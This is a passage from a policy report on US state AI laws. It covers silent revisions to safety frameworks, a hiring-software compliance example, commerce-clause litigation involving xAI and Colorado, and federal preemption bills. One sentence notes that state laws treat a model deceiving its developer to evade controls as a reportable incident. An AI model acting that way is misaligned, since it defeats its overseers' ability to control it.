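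Companies can also change their promises, often in ways that are hard for readers to notice. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces 710 commitments across the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. For 64 percent of the material changes, the company's own account of the revision either left out the change or mentioned it too vaguely to show what had changed. The account left out the change altogether for 30 percent of all material changes.

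Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less open about these than about improvements. On the stricter measure, companies did not disclose 70 percent of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened them.

The study includes framework versions from before SB 53, so it doesn't test compliance with that law. An AI system also did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. Still, the study identifies a gap in all three states' laws: they require a company to justify a material change to its framework but not to list what it changed. Making a list would take a developer very little work, since it already knows what it rewrote, and the same list would serve all three states.

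Regulators still have to decide which companies SB 53 should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort through information about incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, considers these questions. If the three states answer them differently, developers could have different obligations under nearly identical statutes. California may also change its statute, since Governor Newsom's September order asked for recommendations on expanded incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

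### A 40-person firm with a hiring tool

A hypothetical firm has 40 employees and $8 million in revenue. It sells software that scores job applicants, and its customers are employers in Colorado, Illinois, California and New York City. Five sets of rules matter most to the firm, two of them in California.

| Rules | When they apply | Main duties | Exemption for small employers |
|---|---|---|---|
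| Colorado's 2026 law (duties start in 2027) | The score materially influences the decision | Vendor documents the tool; employer gives notice, explains rejections and offers correction and human review | None |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | An employer uses AI in recruitment or hiring | Tell applicants; avoid discriminatory effects; don't use zip codes as a stand-in for race or other protected traits | Almost none |
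| California civil rights rules | The tool makes a hiring decision or helps a person make one | Avoid discrimination; keep records for four years | Fewer than five employees |
| California privacy rules (automated-decision duties start in 2027) | The tool replaces or substantially replaces human judgment | Risk assessment, advance notice and rights for applicants | Most companies with revenue below roughly $28 million |
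| New York City's Local Law 144 | The tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion | Yearly independent bias audit, published summary, ten business days' notice | None |

Illinois also requires employers who use AI to analyze video interviews to notify applicants, explain how the AI works and get their consent before the interview (Corbeels 2026, *State AI Laws*).

Most of these duties fall on the employer, but they also affect the firm. Colorado requires the vendor to supply documentation. California's civil rights rules can treat a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, which exposes the firm to discrimination claims. The firm is probably too small for California's privacy rules to cover it directly, but its larger customers will need information about the software for their own risk assessments. If the firm can't provide it, those customers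 may buy from a competitor.

The hardest part is that the laws apply under different conditions. Colorado's law probably covers the earlier case of the recruiter who considers both a score and the application, but California's privacy rules may not. The Illinois notice rule and California's civil rights rules also apply. New York City's rules don't apply if the recruiter gives the score and the application equal weight, because those rules cover a score only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions.

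If the employer later tells recruiters to give the score the most weight, the city's audit requirement applies, even though nobody has changed the software. The vendor would have to keep asking every customer how its recruiters use the score. A frontier developer doesn't have this problem, because it knows how much computing power it used and how much money it earned.

The assessments also differ. New York City's audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the women's rate is 0.75 of the men's, and the employer must publish that ratio, though the law sets no minimum for it. For California's privacy assessment, the employer must judge whether the benefits of using applicants' data justify the risks to their privacy. The same technical staff can help with both assessments, but one can't replace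 the other.

The firm could treat every use of its software as covered, commission a yearly bias audit, write one set of technical documents detailed enough for Colorado, and give customers template notices for each jurisdiction. Under certain conditions, New York City lets employers share an audit based on several employers' data, so the firm may not need a separate audit for each customer.

State rules come closest to a real conflict over recorded job interviews. Illinois requires an employer to delete an applicant's video within 30 days if the applicant asks. California's civil rights rules require employers to keep data from automated hiring tools for four years, which could include the video. An employer can usually follow the rule of the state where the job is located. But both states' rules might apply to the same applicant for a remote job, and the employer would then need legal advice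 or a hiring process without AI video analysis.

### What small firms pay

The public argument that differing state laws burden small firms comes mostly from groups that represent them. Engine's example of a twelve-state startup is hypothetical, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey measured worry rather than spending. Neither estimates the cost of complying with each additional set of hiring rules, so the size of the burden is uncertain.

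Part of the complaint still holds. If compliance takes one full-time employee, that is 2.5 percent of the small firm's staff but only 0.05 percent of the staff of a developer with 2,000 employees. The small firm also has less money for lawyers, so it's more likely to rely on free guides, which can be wrong. Corbeels's guide for small businesses, published on July 17, 2026, still said that Colorado's 2024 law set a June 30 deadline, though the state had replaced that law about two months earlier. A firm that followed the guide might have spent money on impact assessments the state no longer required.

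Corbeels also argues that many states lack the staff to audit complex AI systems, so a company that ignores the rules may face little immediate consequence. Weak enforcement lowers the average cost of compliance, but the cost falls unfairly on firms that follow the rules. They pay for audits and documents, and competitors that skip these can charge less until somebody sues. Weak enforcement may also partly explain why few audits have been published in New York City.

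Much of the firm's work would remain if a single national law imposed the same duties. It would still have to test for bias and document its software, and its customers would still have to notify applicants. But it would no longer have to compare what triggers each law, maintain several notices or watch four jurisdictions for amendments. Those tasks could be a large part of the total work for a firm this size.

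The patchwork objection is therefore much stronger for hiring tools than for frontier models, yet states have done most of their harmonizing on frontier models, whose developers could easily have paid for the extra legal work. The small firm selling hiring software would gain more from a shared definition of when a score influences a hiring decision enough for the law to apply, because it could stop asking customers how their recruiters use the software. The 2024 compromise, "substantial factor", could have become that definition, but even Colorado has since dropped it.

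## The patchwork argument in court

Companies that find a state law too costly can ask a court to strike it down. The legal counterpart of the patchwork objection is the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that bars states from unduly burdening interstate trade. By early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on such a claim against a state AI law. Most rulings on state AI laws so far concern free speech.

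### What states may not do to interstate trade

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has long inferred that this power also limits the states, even on subjects where Congress has passed no law.

A state can almost never favor its own businesses over competitors from elsewhere. If New York charged its frontier-AI fees only to developers based outside the state, a court would very probably strike them down. But a law that treats all companies alike can survive even if it mainly hurts those from out of state. In *Exxon v. Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court let Maryland ban oil producers from running gas stations, although no company produced or refined oil in Maryland and the ban therefore affected only out-of-state producers.

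Challengers can also argue that a state is regulating conduct that takes place wholly outside its borders, which lawyers call extraterritorial regulation.

Even a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can fail the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which judges decide whether the burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. In that case, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that the boxes would identify them as Arizona-grown. The grower already packed them 31 miles away in California and would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new packing plant. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower.

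Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* calls it ironic that judges could use this doctrine against AI laws that Congress declined to preempt. That refusal gives the laws little legal protection, however, because Congress can let states burden interstate trade only by saying so clearly, and voting down a preemption proposal doesn't do that. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), go further and argue that inaction by Congress gives states no authority to fill the gap with sweeping AI laws. But states' authority to protect their residents' health and safety doesn't come from Congress, and the doctrine only limits how they use it.

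### Mudguards and pig pens

In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court considered a real conflict between state rules. Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards. At least 45 states allowed straight ones, and Arkansas required them, so a truck could not legally travel from Illinois to Arkansas unless someone changed its mudguards on the way. Changing them took two to four hours and could involve welding, which is dangerous on a truck full of explosives. Carriers also handed loaded trailers to one another, so even a company that never drove in Illinois might need the Illinois mudguards.

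Illinois argued that curved mudguards stopped more stones from hitting the cars behind. The trial court found that they were no better than straight ones and created new hazards, such as heat building up around the brakes. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it conflicted with another state's rule, disrupted the exchange of trailers and did little for safety. Justice William Douglas wrote that the Court would have upheld the law if the only problem had been the cost of adapting to it, which was initially $4,500 to $45,840 for each carrier in the case.

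*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) concerned a state law that was expected to raise producers' costs but did not conflict with other states' laws. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in pens too small to turn around in. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, and the producers expected their costs to rise by 9.2 percent. They argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa.

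All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if, in practice, it controls what people do in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that many state laws, maybe most, have that effect. He read the older cases as being about protectionist laws, such as those that tied a seller's prices in one state to its prices in another.

The producers lost five to four, and the justices disagreed about balancing. Three of the five in the majority thought judges had no way to weigh the treatment of pigs against money. But five justices, including one of those three, thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and six wanted to keep the *Pike* test. A technology company with good evidence of its costs could therefore still win.

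The American Innovators Network, which represents smaller technology companies, focuses on a question *Ross* left open. Its memo *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025) points to a passage in the decision suggesting that a state might exceed its authority by regulating conduct that happens entirely outside its borders and does no harm within them. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* adds that the ban on extraterritorial laws rests on several parts of the Constitution, so a company that loses under the commerce clause could bring a claim under another.

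### Are online services different?

In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge blocked a New York law against sending minors harmful sexual material online. She reasoned that a website couldn't keep New Yorkers out, so the law would govern websites everywhere. She also reasoned that the internet, like the railroads, needed uniform national rules. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* takes a similar view of online markets and warns against making companies treat "California bits" differently from "New York bits".

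In a 2001 Yale Law Journal article responding to *Pataki*, the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Alan Sykes argued that websites could increasingly identify where their visitors were, and that many valid state laws affect people elsewhere. Both points have become stronger, since websites now routinely apply different rules by state and *Ross* confirmed that out-of-state effects alone don't invalidate a law.

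In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court also upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The case was about free speech and didn't settle the commerce question, but it left national websites with a state rule to follow. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* concludes that President Trump's order to challenge state AI laws is at odds with how the doctrine has evolved.

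The case for special treatment is stronger for frontier models than for websites. Frazier argues on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, that a farmer can build separate pens for California's pork, but a lab can't afford fifty training runs. Any training change that one state demands will therefore reach every customer. The pork producers had a similar problem, since they sell cuts of one pig in many states, and they still lost. But Frazier is right that training is harder to divide. If two states gave contradictory orders about how to train a model, the developer would be worse off than the truckers in *Bibb*, who could change their mudguards.

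### The frontier laws under the doctrine

The laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish documents and report incidents, and Illinois also requires an audit. None of the laws specifies how developers must train their models.

The three laws don't obviously discriminate against out-of-state developers either, because the revenue and computing thresholds are the same wherever a developer is based. Several of the largest developers are in California, so California's law burdens the state's own businesses too.

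Challengers have a slightly stronger argument under the balancing test. Perault and Ramaswamy argued in September 2025 that bills such as those in California and New York impose costs outside the state that far outweigh the local benefits. New York's bill then still banned the release of unreasonably risky models. Dropping that ban weakened their argument, because the remaining requirements are mostly paperwork. A challenger could say that the paperwork achieves little because the leading developers published safety frameworks anyway, but then it also adds little burden.

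The law firm Akerman expected Illinois's SB 315 to survive a commerce-clause challenge because it covers only the largest developers and because preventing mass casualties is among a state's most important duties. Even a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained* says the doctrine "isn't an obstacle to all state AI regulation".

New York's RAISE Act applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York, while California's SB 53 has no such limit. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* concludes that this may give New York's law a better chance of surviving a commerce-clause challenge.

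Suppose a Texas company trains a frontier model in Texas and offers it only to Texans. The RAISE Act wouldn't apply, but SB 53's wording doesn't clearly exempt the company. The company could argue that California is regulating conduct with no connection to the state, the kind of case *Ross* left open. California would have a good answer, because its courts presume that state statutes don't govern conduct wholly outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it. A judge could therefore read that limit into SB 53 instead of striking it down. This difference between the two acts matters little for today's leading developers, whose models people use in every state.

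Matching laws weaken any claim of inconsistent burdens, because a developer that can satisfy all three states with one framework is not in the truckers' position. Judges have sometimes also considered what would happen if many or all states passed a similar law. If all fifty copied SB 53, a developer would need one framework and many filings, which would be tedious but possible. It would have a much stronger case if each state wrote its own definition of catastrophic risk. According to Akerman, the federal-equivalence clause in Illinois's law also helps the state's defense, because a common federal standard could replace the state's own.

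Making state laws match doesn't affect claims that one law by itself imposes too great a burden for its benefits. It also doesn't affect claims about free speech, vagueness or equal protection, which companies and the Justice Department have relied on more heavily so far.

### Colorado

Elon Musk's company xAI made the clearest commerce-clause claim in a current AI case when it sued Colorado's attorney general on April 9, 2026, over the state's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. In *xAI v. Weiser*, the company brought six claims based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Its free-speech claim alleged that the law would force it to adopt the state's views on controversial subjects. Its commerce claim alleged that Colorado was regulating the development and deployment of AI outside the state, HR Dive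 reports. To win the commerce claim after *Ross*, xAI must prove more than the law's effect on what it does outside Colorado.

The United States joined the case on April 24, arguing that the law violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. The Justice Department's complaint doesn't raise the patchwork objection, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that it doesn't mention any effects on interstate commerce.

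This is surprising because the department had created an AI Litigation Task Force in January, on the president's orders, to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department memo that set it up, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), quotes the president's complaint about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". It isn't clear that the task force was behind the Colorado filing. The department's press release didn't mention it, and according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), the department didn't immediately answer when asked. But Colorado's law was the only one the president's order had singled out.

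Three days later, with all parties in agreement, a magistrate judge put enforcement on hold. His order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. The attorney general can't investigate or punish any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

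Suppose Colorado adopts its final rules on February 1, 2027. xAI then has until March 1 to file. If the court refuses the injunction on June 1, the attorney general can act only on violations after June 15. Companies' duties under the new law would have begun on January 1, but the state could not punish anyone for violating them during the first five and a half months.

Colorado held its hearing on the draft rules on October 26, the date given in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). By mid-November, the docket showed no request for an injunction and no ruling on the claims. The replacement law dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was the main target of the federal complaint, so both xAI and the department may need new arguments.

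### Minnesota, California and Montana

The Justice Department's other intervention was more limited. Minnesota bans websites and apps from letting users make realistic fake nude images of identifiable people, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued in July 2026, making only a free-speech claim. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department filed a statement in August that took no position on xAI's request for an injunction. The department argued that the law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. These points are close to the patchwork objection, but the department raised them only as comments on xAI's free-speech case.

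The trial judge refused the injunction on September 4. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he found that xAI had waited too long and wouldn't suffer irreparable harm, and he didn't discuss whether the law was constitutional. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court put the law on hold on October 2 while the lawsuit continues.

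xAI has also challenged a California law, separate from SB 53, that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data. A trial court refused to block it, and xAI appealed. In Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, California defends the law as serving an important interest in transparency. In Montana, a political committee used AI to add pride flags and preferred pronouns to photos of candidates. It won an injunction against the state's election deepfake law in September, though only for itself and its treasurer, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*.

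| Law | Commerce-clause claim | Other claims | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, automated decisions | Yes, by xAI | Free speech, due process, equal protection | No ruling; enforcement on hold |
| Minnesota, fake nude images | No | Free speech | Law on hold during the lawsuit |
| California, training-data disclosure | No | Mainly free speech and trade secrets | Injunction denied; appeal pending in July |
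| Montana, election deepfakes | No | Free speech, vagueness | Injunction for the plaintiffs only |
| California, New York and Illinois, frontier AI | No known suit | No known suit | SB 53 in force; New York's law begins in 2027 and the main Illinois duties in 2028 |

The task force can't displace any of these laws by itself. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department identifies a law and refers it, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. The Commerce Department missed its March deadline to publish a list of burdensome laws. In November the Justice Department announced another AI task force, but *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes its job as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

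### The risk that matching laws share

Nobody appears to have sued over the three frontier laws. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an overview from late October, covers the fights over Colorado's and Montana's laws but mentions none over the frontier laws. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois act, so they are unlikely to challenge it. Akerman doesn't expect courts to seriously examine the act before the middle of 2027.

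A free-speech challenge would probably be more dangerous to these laws than one about commerce. Judges are much more lenient when a state makes businesses disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information than when it makes them state opinions. Akerman thinks the Illinois disclosures look factual, since developers describe their own procedures, audits and incidents. It contrasts them with a California law that made social media companies reveal their opinions on what counts as hate speech or misinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that requirement problematic.

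That may be too optimistic about the risk assessments. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked a California requirement that online businesses report on how their services might expose children to harmful content, partly because it made the businesses give opinions about harm. A developer could argue that its estimate of whether a model might help build a weapon is also an opinion, not a fact. California could answer that weapons and cyberattacks are very different from content a state merely dislikes, and that the frontier laws let developers set their own danger thresholds.

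If a court accepted the developer's argument against SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws would be vulnerable too, because they require nearly the same summaries. A Ninth Circuit ruling wouldn't bind federal courts in those states, but lawyers there would cite it, and a Supreme Court ruling would settle the question for all three states. A successful vagueness challenge to one law would also threaten the others where they share wording. Akerman lists "meaningful human oversight" and "materially contribute" among the unclear phrases in the Illinois act, and both come from the shared text. It expects a vagueness claim to be hard to win, though, because judges tolerate more uncertainty in civil regulation than in criminal law.

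The Future of Privacy Forum points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act both have severability clauses, which keep the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part. A court could strike down the requirement to publish risk assessments and leave the duty to report incidents. Illinois's audit requirement and the ownership statements that New York and Illinois require would raise separate questions, because California's law contains neither.

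## The patchwork argument in Congress and the White House

Congress can displace state AI laws by statute, so companies that oppose those laws don't have to win in court. Opponents of state regulation have asked Congress to do this since 2025. Their first proposal would have replaced the state rules with almost nothing. By December 2026, the main bills in Congress borrowed heavily from the state laws and left stricter ones in force.

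### The ten-year moratorium

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. States could still have enforced laws that make AI easier to build or use, and laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the research group LawAI, Bullock (2026) writes that the moratorium would have replaced the laws it blocked with "essentially nothing".

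That would have spared companies the cost of complying with differing state laws, but also most of the cost of regulation itself. The patchwork objection justifies removing only the first cost.

State officials of both parties objected to the moratorium. In June 2025, 260 state legislators signed a letter to Congress arguing that it would stop states from responding to new problems. Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat, organized the letter. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium.

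Supporters in the Senate tied the moratorium to federal broadband money and then offered to shorten it to five years. But on July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

The margin of the vote to remove the moratorium exaggerates the Senate's opposition to preemption. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the removal effort, had objected to removing state protections without replacing them, and that December she proposed her own national framework. *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from her office, presents the framework as "one rulebook" that would solve the patchwork while protecting children and creators.

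The vote left California and New York free to pursue their frontier AI laws, which the moratorium would have kept them from enforcing until the mid-2030s. That July, California state senator Scott Wiener expanded his bill SB 53 to require more transparency from frontier developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act a month earlier.

### An order that relies on pressure

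President Trump returned to the subject on December 11, 2025, with Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president can't repeal state laws, so he tried to discourage states from keeping them. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a litigation task force and the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband grants, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The money at risk is what remains of a state's grant after it has paid to build its networks.

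The order set no safety rules for companies. If a state had repealed its frontier AI law to protect its broadband funding, no federal rules would have replaced that law.

Almost a year later, the order has produced few legal results. The Justice Department joined one lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 law, and Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled on it. The Commerce Department missed its deadline for the list. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement on state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the proposed statement treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

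Implied preemption means that a federal law overrides a state law without an express provision, usually because the two conflict. But a policy statement gives only the agency's opinion, and a court would have to find the conflict. The privacy group EPIC told the commission that it has no authority to preempt state law. The commission had also used Colorado's law as an example, even though the state had replaced that law about seven weeks earlier.

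The order may have had more influence on legislators than on judges. Brennen's count of new AI laws fell slightly between 2025 and 2026. The White House may have deterred some states, but the count would also drop because the legislatures of Texas, Montana and several other states don't hold regular sessions in even years. Colorado's retreat isn't clear evidence of the order's influence either, because its governor had wanted changes since 2024.

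The order did not deter the states with the strongest frontier laws. New York and Illinois both enacted theirs after it was issued. In Connecticut, Governor Lamont signed SB 5 even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association had asked him to veto it on the grounds that it risked creating a "fragmented regulatory environment".

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The White House at least mentioned a federal replacement, but "minimally burdensome" refers to the burden on companies, not to how much the standard should protect people. EPIC called the plan "light on protection". The industry association welcomed it, though its president, Matt Schruers, also warned that an overly restrictive approach might invite legal challenge.

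In November 2025, his association's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, had estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Around $561 billion of this, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Most of the figure reflects forecast economic growth if states stopped regulating AI, and it has little to do with the compliance costs that companies complain of.

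### State text in federal bills

In June 2026, the debate in Congress moved from blocking state AI laws to copying them. Members who wanted national rules for frontier models could now start from the text that California, New York and Illinois shared. The proposals since then mostly build on that text, but they differ on how to treat stricter state laws.

| Proposal (2026) | Main federal duties or powers | Stricter state frontier laws |
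|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, audits every six months | Blocked for three years |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Duties based on the three state laws | Blocked |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Similar duties, plus emergency orders against dangerous models | Blocked on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Anthropic's leaked draft, October | Outside evaluations; a court must approve any order to stop a model | Blocked, including state orders to suspend a model |
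| Revised FRONTIER Act, November | Evaluations and a power to block dangerous models | Allowed |
| MONITOR Act, December | Government approval before release | Allowed |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards, liability | Allowed |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, wrote the Great American AI Act draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), they warned against making innovators "navigate dozens of different legal regimes". They also used the patchwork objection to argue for protecting people, saying that safeguards shouldn't depend on a person's zip code because the most advanced systems reach people in every state.

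The argument for a federal law is better than the one for the moratorium. Residents of Ohio benefit from California's law only if developers apply it nationally and California keeps it, and Ohioans have no say in either. A federal law would protect them directly.

### What the June draft took from the states

Bullock found that some of the draft's transparency provisions come almost word for word from SB 53. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The draft keeps California's 15-day deadline for incident reports, so the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois would not apply while the preemption lasted.

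On other points, the draft is stricter than the state laws. A developer would have to report some incidents even if nobody was hurt. But the draft leaves out cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls, which all three state laws include.

The biggest addition is a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organization. Within the first year, and every six months after that, it would check whether a large developer was following the law and whether its safeguards were adequate. In Illinois, an auditor only has to check whether the developer is following the developer's own framework. Federal officials could also write rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and revoke auditors' licenses, while Illinois gave its agency no explicit power to make rules.

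Bullock considers this a strong reason for federal action, because he doubts that a state agency could police auditors as well as the Commerce Department. He also argues that SB 53 can demand little of companies. xAI, for example, complies by publishing a bare framework that describes its safeguards in general terms, and California can't realistically make the company add detail. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for frameworks.

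Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. The draft is unclear about what happens if an auditor finds a developer's safeguards inadequate. CAISI could fine the company for refusing to hire an auditor, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's findings.

The whistleblower section is weaker than California's. It protects employees who report violations of federal AI law, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law. The draft also omits the ownership statements that New York and Illinois require.

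Under the draft, fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that filed an incident report 30 days late could therefore owe up to $30 million. The Future of Privacy Forum still thinks the draft may be more lenient than the state laws in some cases, because those laws don't clearly limit a continuing violation to one fine a day.

### How far a three-year ceiling would reach

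In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. They could still apply general laws and regulate how companies offer or use a finished product. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal rules.

Supporters could say the clause displaces only the three frontier laws, which the federal duties would replace. Bullock would accept an exchange that narrow, but he doubts courts would read the clause that way, because the draft defines development to include training, fine-tuning and testing a model before release.

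Suppose a state requires companies to stop their chatbots from encouraging self-harm. If a company can comply by adding a filter to the finished chatbot, the law regulates deployment and should survive. If the only practical way to comply is to retrain the model, a court could decide that the law really regulates development.

The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), when it held that federal law preempted a California ban on selling certain pork. The ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which Congress had barred states from doing. California's later pork law survived in *Ross*, but that case concerned the dormant commerce clause rather than an express ban by Congress.

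According to Bullock, the draft would almost certainly displace Colorado's new law on automated decisions, California's training-data law and parts of the Texas AI law, including its ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also displace Idaho's chatbot safety law. Republicans control both Texas and Idaho, so broad federal preemption would remove protections their own party passed. Gizmodo reports that Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, proposed a citizens' bill of rights for AI in late 2025.

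The consumer group Public Citizen called the draft a "disastrous proposal". Its counsel J.B. Branch objected that Congress would take powers from the states now and rely on federal testing and oversight systems that don't yet exist. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

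Bullock was most concerned about future state laws. As models become more capable, states will probably want stricter rules in 2027, 2028 and 2029, and the ceiling would block many of them. The three-year limit reduces the harm, but three years is a long time for frontier AI, and if Congress failed to act in that time, the country would be left with rules from 2026. He concluded that the draft had the best federal safety framework so far but would do more harm than good without narrower preemption.

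### OpenAI's blueprint

On June 2, two days before the congressional draft, OpenAI published its own plan, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). The plan completes reverse federalism by proposing a national framework that uses the "emerging consensus" in state frontier laws.

*OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes OpenAI's proposal that Congress preempt state laws on frontier safety in exchange for a set of duties for AI developers. These include severe-risk evaluations, published safety frameworks, independent audits, incident reports, security for model weights and whistleblower protections. OpenAI also rejected a blanket exemption from liability. States could keep their laws on other subjects, such as hiring software, but could not add to the frontier rules.

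Mowshowitz thought this could be an acceptable deal if the details were good, but many of them were missing. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release before a key part of the plan had real force. The institute also questioned building a private industry of assessors for only about five frontier labs, which the government might assess faster and more independently. It called liability the hardest part to pin down because OpenAI had stated it only as a principle.

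If preemption began the day the president signed the law but CAISI needed two years to hire its experts, states would lose working laws before the agency could do its job. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until the federal system was running.

### The July bill

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their preemption clause when they introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Despite the word "new," the summary lists existing laws as targets: SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It gives no end date for the preemption.

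States could continue to protect minors, regulate companies that deploy AI and decide what their own agencies buy. More importantly, the wording might have let a state again pass a ban like New York's original one on releasing unreasonably risky models, because that ban was not a transparency rule, an audit or a reporting duty. Developers would surely have challenged a new ban.

The bill also changed which companies face the heavier duties. A developer would count as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A startup that earned $300 million and spent $4 billion would therefore count as large, though it is exempt from the main duties under the state laws because its revenue is below $500 million. According to the summary, federal officials could raise these thresholds by rule, but it mentions no power to lower them.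 An administration that disliked the law could therefore reduce the number of companies the law covers.

The Commerce Secretary would gain the power to restrict a model's development or use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No state frontier law provides this power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Companies could contest the order at a hearing and in court.

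The patchwork objection still had Democratic support. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Rep. Scott Peters of California praised the bill for setting uniform standards instead of a fifty-state patchwork. But even a narrow ceiling worried safety groups. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, asked senators for binding standards and a federal floor that states could exceed. The House had not voted. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the floor.

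### Anthropic's condition and its leaked draft

Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium. In a New York Times essay that June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called instead for a national transparency standard, which could override state laws only after Congress adopted it.

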